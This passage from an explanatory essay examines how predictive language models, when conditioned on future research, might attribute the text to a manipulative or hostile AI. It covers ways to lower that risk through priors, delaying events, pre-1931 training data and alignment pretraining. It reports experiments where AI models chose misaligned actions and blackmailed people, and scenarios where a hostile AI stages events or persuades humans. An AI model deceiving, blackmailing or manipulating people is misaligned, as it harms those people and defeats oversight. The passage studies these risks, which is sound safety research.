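Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability doesn't compound forever, because the model should eventually attribute the research to a predictive model like itself. They still consider this dangerous, since the most likely model of that kind may not be aligned. They conclude that the problem rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which a system breaks a hard question into small ones and builds later answers on earlier ones.

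A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested raising the standard gradually by training a model on its own outputs. The user would keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist, while each round of training raised the quality of work the model associated with that description. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from a human author to a deceptive AI, but found it plausible that small steps could still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model. Training on these outputs also adds AI-written text to the data, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make the model more likely to predict an AI author next time.

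## Lowering the prior probability of a manipulative source

A user can reduce the chance of manipulation by choosing a weaker condition, which lowers the update factor, or by lowering the prior odds of a manipulative source, which that factor multiplies. In the earlier example with prior odds of 1 to 999, a condition that natural sources meet one time in 100 took 6.51 bits of selection and gave a 9.1% chance of manipulation. If the prior odds were a hundred times lower, the user could choose a condition that natural sources meet only one time in 10,000, which takes 13.15 bits, and the chance of manipulation would still be 9.1%. The lower prior odds allow 6.64 (log₂ 100) more bits of selection at the same chance of manipulation, or one more bit for each halving.

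### Events that delay AI

Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on events that would make powerful AI less likely in the predicted world. Their list includes a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, a solar flare, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. These events have to be fairly likely according to the model, but they don't have to be desirable.

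Jermyn proposed a milder event, in which the United States bans the export of designs for machine-learning chips. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so a ban would delay production by a few years while companies built new factories in the United States. Jermyn thought a model would assign this a reasonable probability, given the country's history of protectionism.

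Such an event can prevent a hostile AI from appearing later, but it can't remove one that already exists, and that AI could stage the event. The table uses invented numbers, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and a 2% chance that one appears during the years the model predicts.

| Condition | Natural chance | Selection bits | Hostile AI already exists | One appears later | Total risk |
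|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.01% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Export ban | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Lost factories | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 9.1% | 0.01% | 9.1% |

The war almost eliminates later AIs, yet it is much the worst choice, because it makes an existing AI about 900 times as likely. If an existing AI can always meet condition E, then

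P(AI exists | E) = P(AI exists) / P(E)

P(E) is at most one, so the result is never below the model's prior probability that such an AI exists. Hubinger and colleagues describe this lower limit. Only conditioning on something that the AI satisfies less often than natural worlds do could give a lower probability.

### Why the order matters

Jermyn also considered a larger change, a religion that sees dignity only in human work and turns people away from AI research and towards exploring space. A hostile AI that wanted to look harmless might encourage such a religion. Jermyn therefore advised making AI unlikely before asking for unusual human conduct.

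Suppose the religion takes ten years to spread and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening naturally. The other numbers are those in the table, and any hostile AI that appears during those ten years can stage whatever comes afterwards. If the user asks only for the religion, the chance that a hostile AI is behind it is 67%. If an export ban comes first, the chance falls to 23%, because few AIs appear in time to stage the religion. If the same ban comes after the religion, the chance rises to 95%, because the ban doesn't stop the AIs that appeared earlier and is another unlikely event they can stage.

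Even 23% is high. Jermyn suggested starting with very mild conditions and exploring perhaps a month at a time, to look for a likely path that humans could take by themselves.

### Shorter forecasts and better-built AIs

Asking only about the near future makes it less likely that the source is a later AI. This doesn't require an unlikely event, so it uses no selection bits, but it leaves less time for research. Jermyn tried to get more from a five-year forecast by having the predicted researchers concentrate on the most important problems, or by asking them afterwards what they wish they had worked on. However, a user who asks for a complete solution within five years loses the advantage because the update factor is larger.

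Conditioning on better-built AIs is meant to make more AIs friendly without changing how many there are. The prompt might describe a world where all the major laboratories use whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), or where they test their systems far more thoroughly than real ones do. As with the news reports discussed earlier, the user has to know which methods would work. If one natural world in ten fits the description, the condition adds 3.3 bits of selection and makes it up to ten times as likely that the source is a hostile AI that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues see this approach mainly as a backstop in case a prompt meant to exclude AIs fails.

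### Changing the training data

The floor depends on the model's beliefs, so changing the training data can lower it even though conditioning on the future can't. One option is to train only on text from before some date and predict no further than the present. If a model with current data assigns a 1% probability to a hostile AI already existing, and a model with data ending ten years earlier assigns 0.01%, the second model allows about 6.6 more bits of selection. But it has less training data, and the user can ask only about a period that is already over.

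An approach that takes fewer resources is to train a model on all available data and prompt it with an alternative past. Data up to 2022 contains plenty of evidence that no nuclear war happened in 2020. If a prompt reports one, the model might treat the report as fiction or as the work of a superintelligence that manipulated the past. Developers could remove the contradicting evidence from the data, but the model might then learn to predict the filter.

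Even with a strict cut-off, a model might infer from its own size and design that somebody later built it, and so keep predicting histories that lead to powerful AI.

Another proposal is to keep recent data but remove everything that AIs wrote. Hubinger and colleagues compare the process that collects training data to a camera. If the camera never records AI-written text, the model might learn never to predict any, even in a world full of AIs. A few missed documents would make the model less likely to learn this rule, and nobody knows how to make it learn this rule instead of another that fits the same data. A hostile superintelligence could also persuade humans to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter.

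### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have built models from old text, mostly for historical research and for studying how models generalise. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, the family has cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 and was trained on 80 billion tokens. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar project in classical Chinese.

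The largest such model in English is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with talkie and two modern models (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Both tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Data up to | Parameters | School science (ARC-Easy) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) |
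|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

On these tests, talkie scores about the same as a 2019 model an eighth of its size. Part of the gap comes from the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

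Scanning errors also limit these models. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

Given a few sample programs, talkie can write very simple Python, including a decoder that differs by one character from the encoder in its prompt. That is impressive for a model trained on almost no text about digital computers, but alignment research is much harder. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. A model that describes the future this way is unlikely to predict an AI author, or anyone who could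 solve the user's problem.

Later cut-offs would be more useful. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, built so that financial forecasts can't draw on later news. A model from this series might predate most AI-written text and still contain modern computer science. But according to Luo and colleagues, the largest models of this type have four billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

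Text from after the cut-off dates also leaks into the training data. An early version of talkie described Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the final version can give some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalogue had dated by their first issue.

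When asked about events after its cut-off, no historical model showed real knowledge in more than 0.9% of its answers, even by a lenient standard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because talkie gave fully correct answers about only 34.5% of events before its cut-off, and the other models did much worse. A model may therefore have absorbed later facts that it can't recall when asked.

Modern AI can also influence a model trained on old text through the tools used to build it. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription systems sometimes insert modern facts into old books. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during its chat training, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed TypewriterLM's training answers to contain only words from the historical source, apart from a short list of function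 words.

### Changing how the data portray AI

Developers could instead keep modern text and change what it contains about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This filtering meant replacing 9.3% of the main training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

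The test had 4,174 questions. Each question put an AI assistant in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any chat training.

| Training data | Questions used to write the synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
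| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. After all four models received the same chat training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven tests of ability was about four percentage points lower. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and questions with two options are a simple test of conduct.

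Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in midtraining, a late stage before chat training. Later experiments have mostly used this method, which takes less compute, with mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The expected differences appeared on Tice and colleagues' questions, though they were smaller. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, examples of good behaviour had no consistent advantage over examples of misbehaviour. OpenAI suggests that stories of misbehaviour may make later training more effective, somewhat as inoculation prompting does.

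Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a larger benefit. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where an AI can blackmail someone to reach its goal, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its original training data led it to expect of AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Announcing Geodesic Research*, from the group behind the original experiment, points out that Kutasov and colleagues don't give enough detail to replicate their work.

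The effect can also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about AI dispatchers who assign ships' crews by a fair charter instead of by price. The model was then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples where both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%.

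### An AI's conduct and a hidden author

Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean how a model tends to behave when it plays a particular character. The argument about selection instead concerns the probability the model gives to a manipulative AI having written a text. That probability is the chance that an AI wrote the text, multiplied by the chance that such an AI is manipulative. The experiments provide evidence about the second factor at most, because the questions specify that the model is an AI.

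On a generous reading, the fall from 45% to 9% means that the model now assigns a fifth of the earlier probability to an AI being hostile, which would give the user 2.3 bits. But language models wrote the 15 million synthetic documents, all of which are about AI, so adding them might also make the model more likely to predict an AI author. If the probability of an AI author doubled, the user would gain only 1.3 bits. Removing discussion of AI should not have this side effect, but on the same reading, the fall from 45% to 31% would give only about half a bit.

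A model's conduct also may not match its beliefs. After the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' model had mostly stopped following the charter, but it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Similarly, a model could behave well and still predict hostile AIs elsewhere. OpenAI's weak results don't settle the question either, because the documents could have changed what the model expects of other AIs without changing how the model itself behaves.

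Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could test the prior directly. They could give all four models the same unsigned research, at several levels of quality, and measure the probability each assigns to the author being a human, an honest AI or an AI with a hidden aim.
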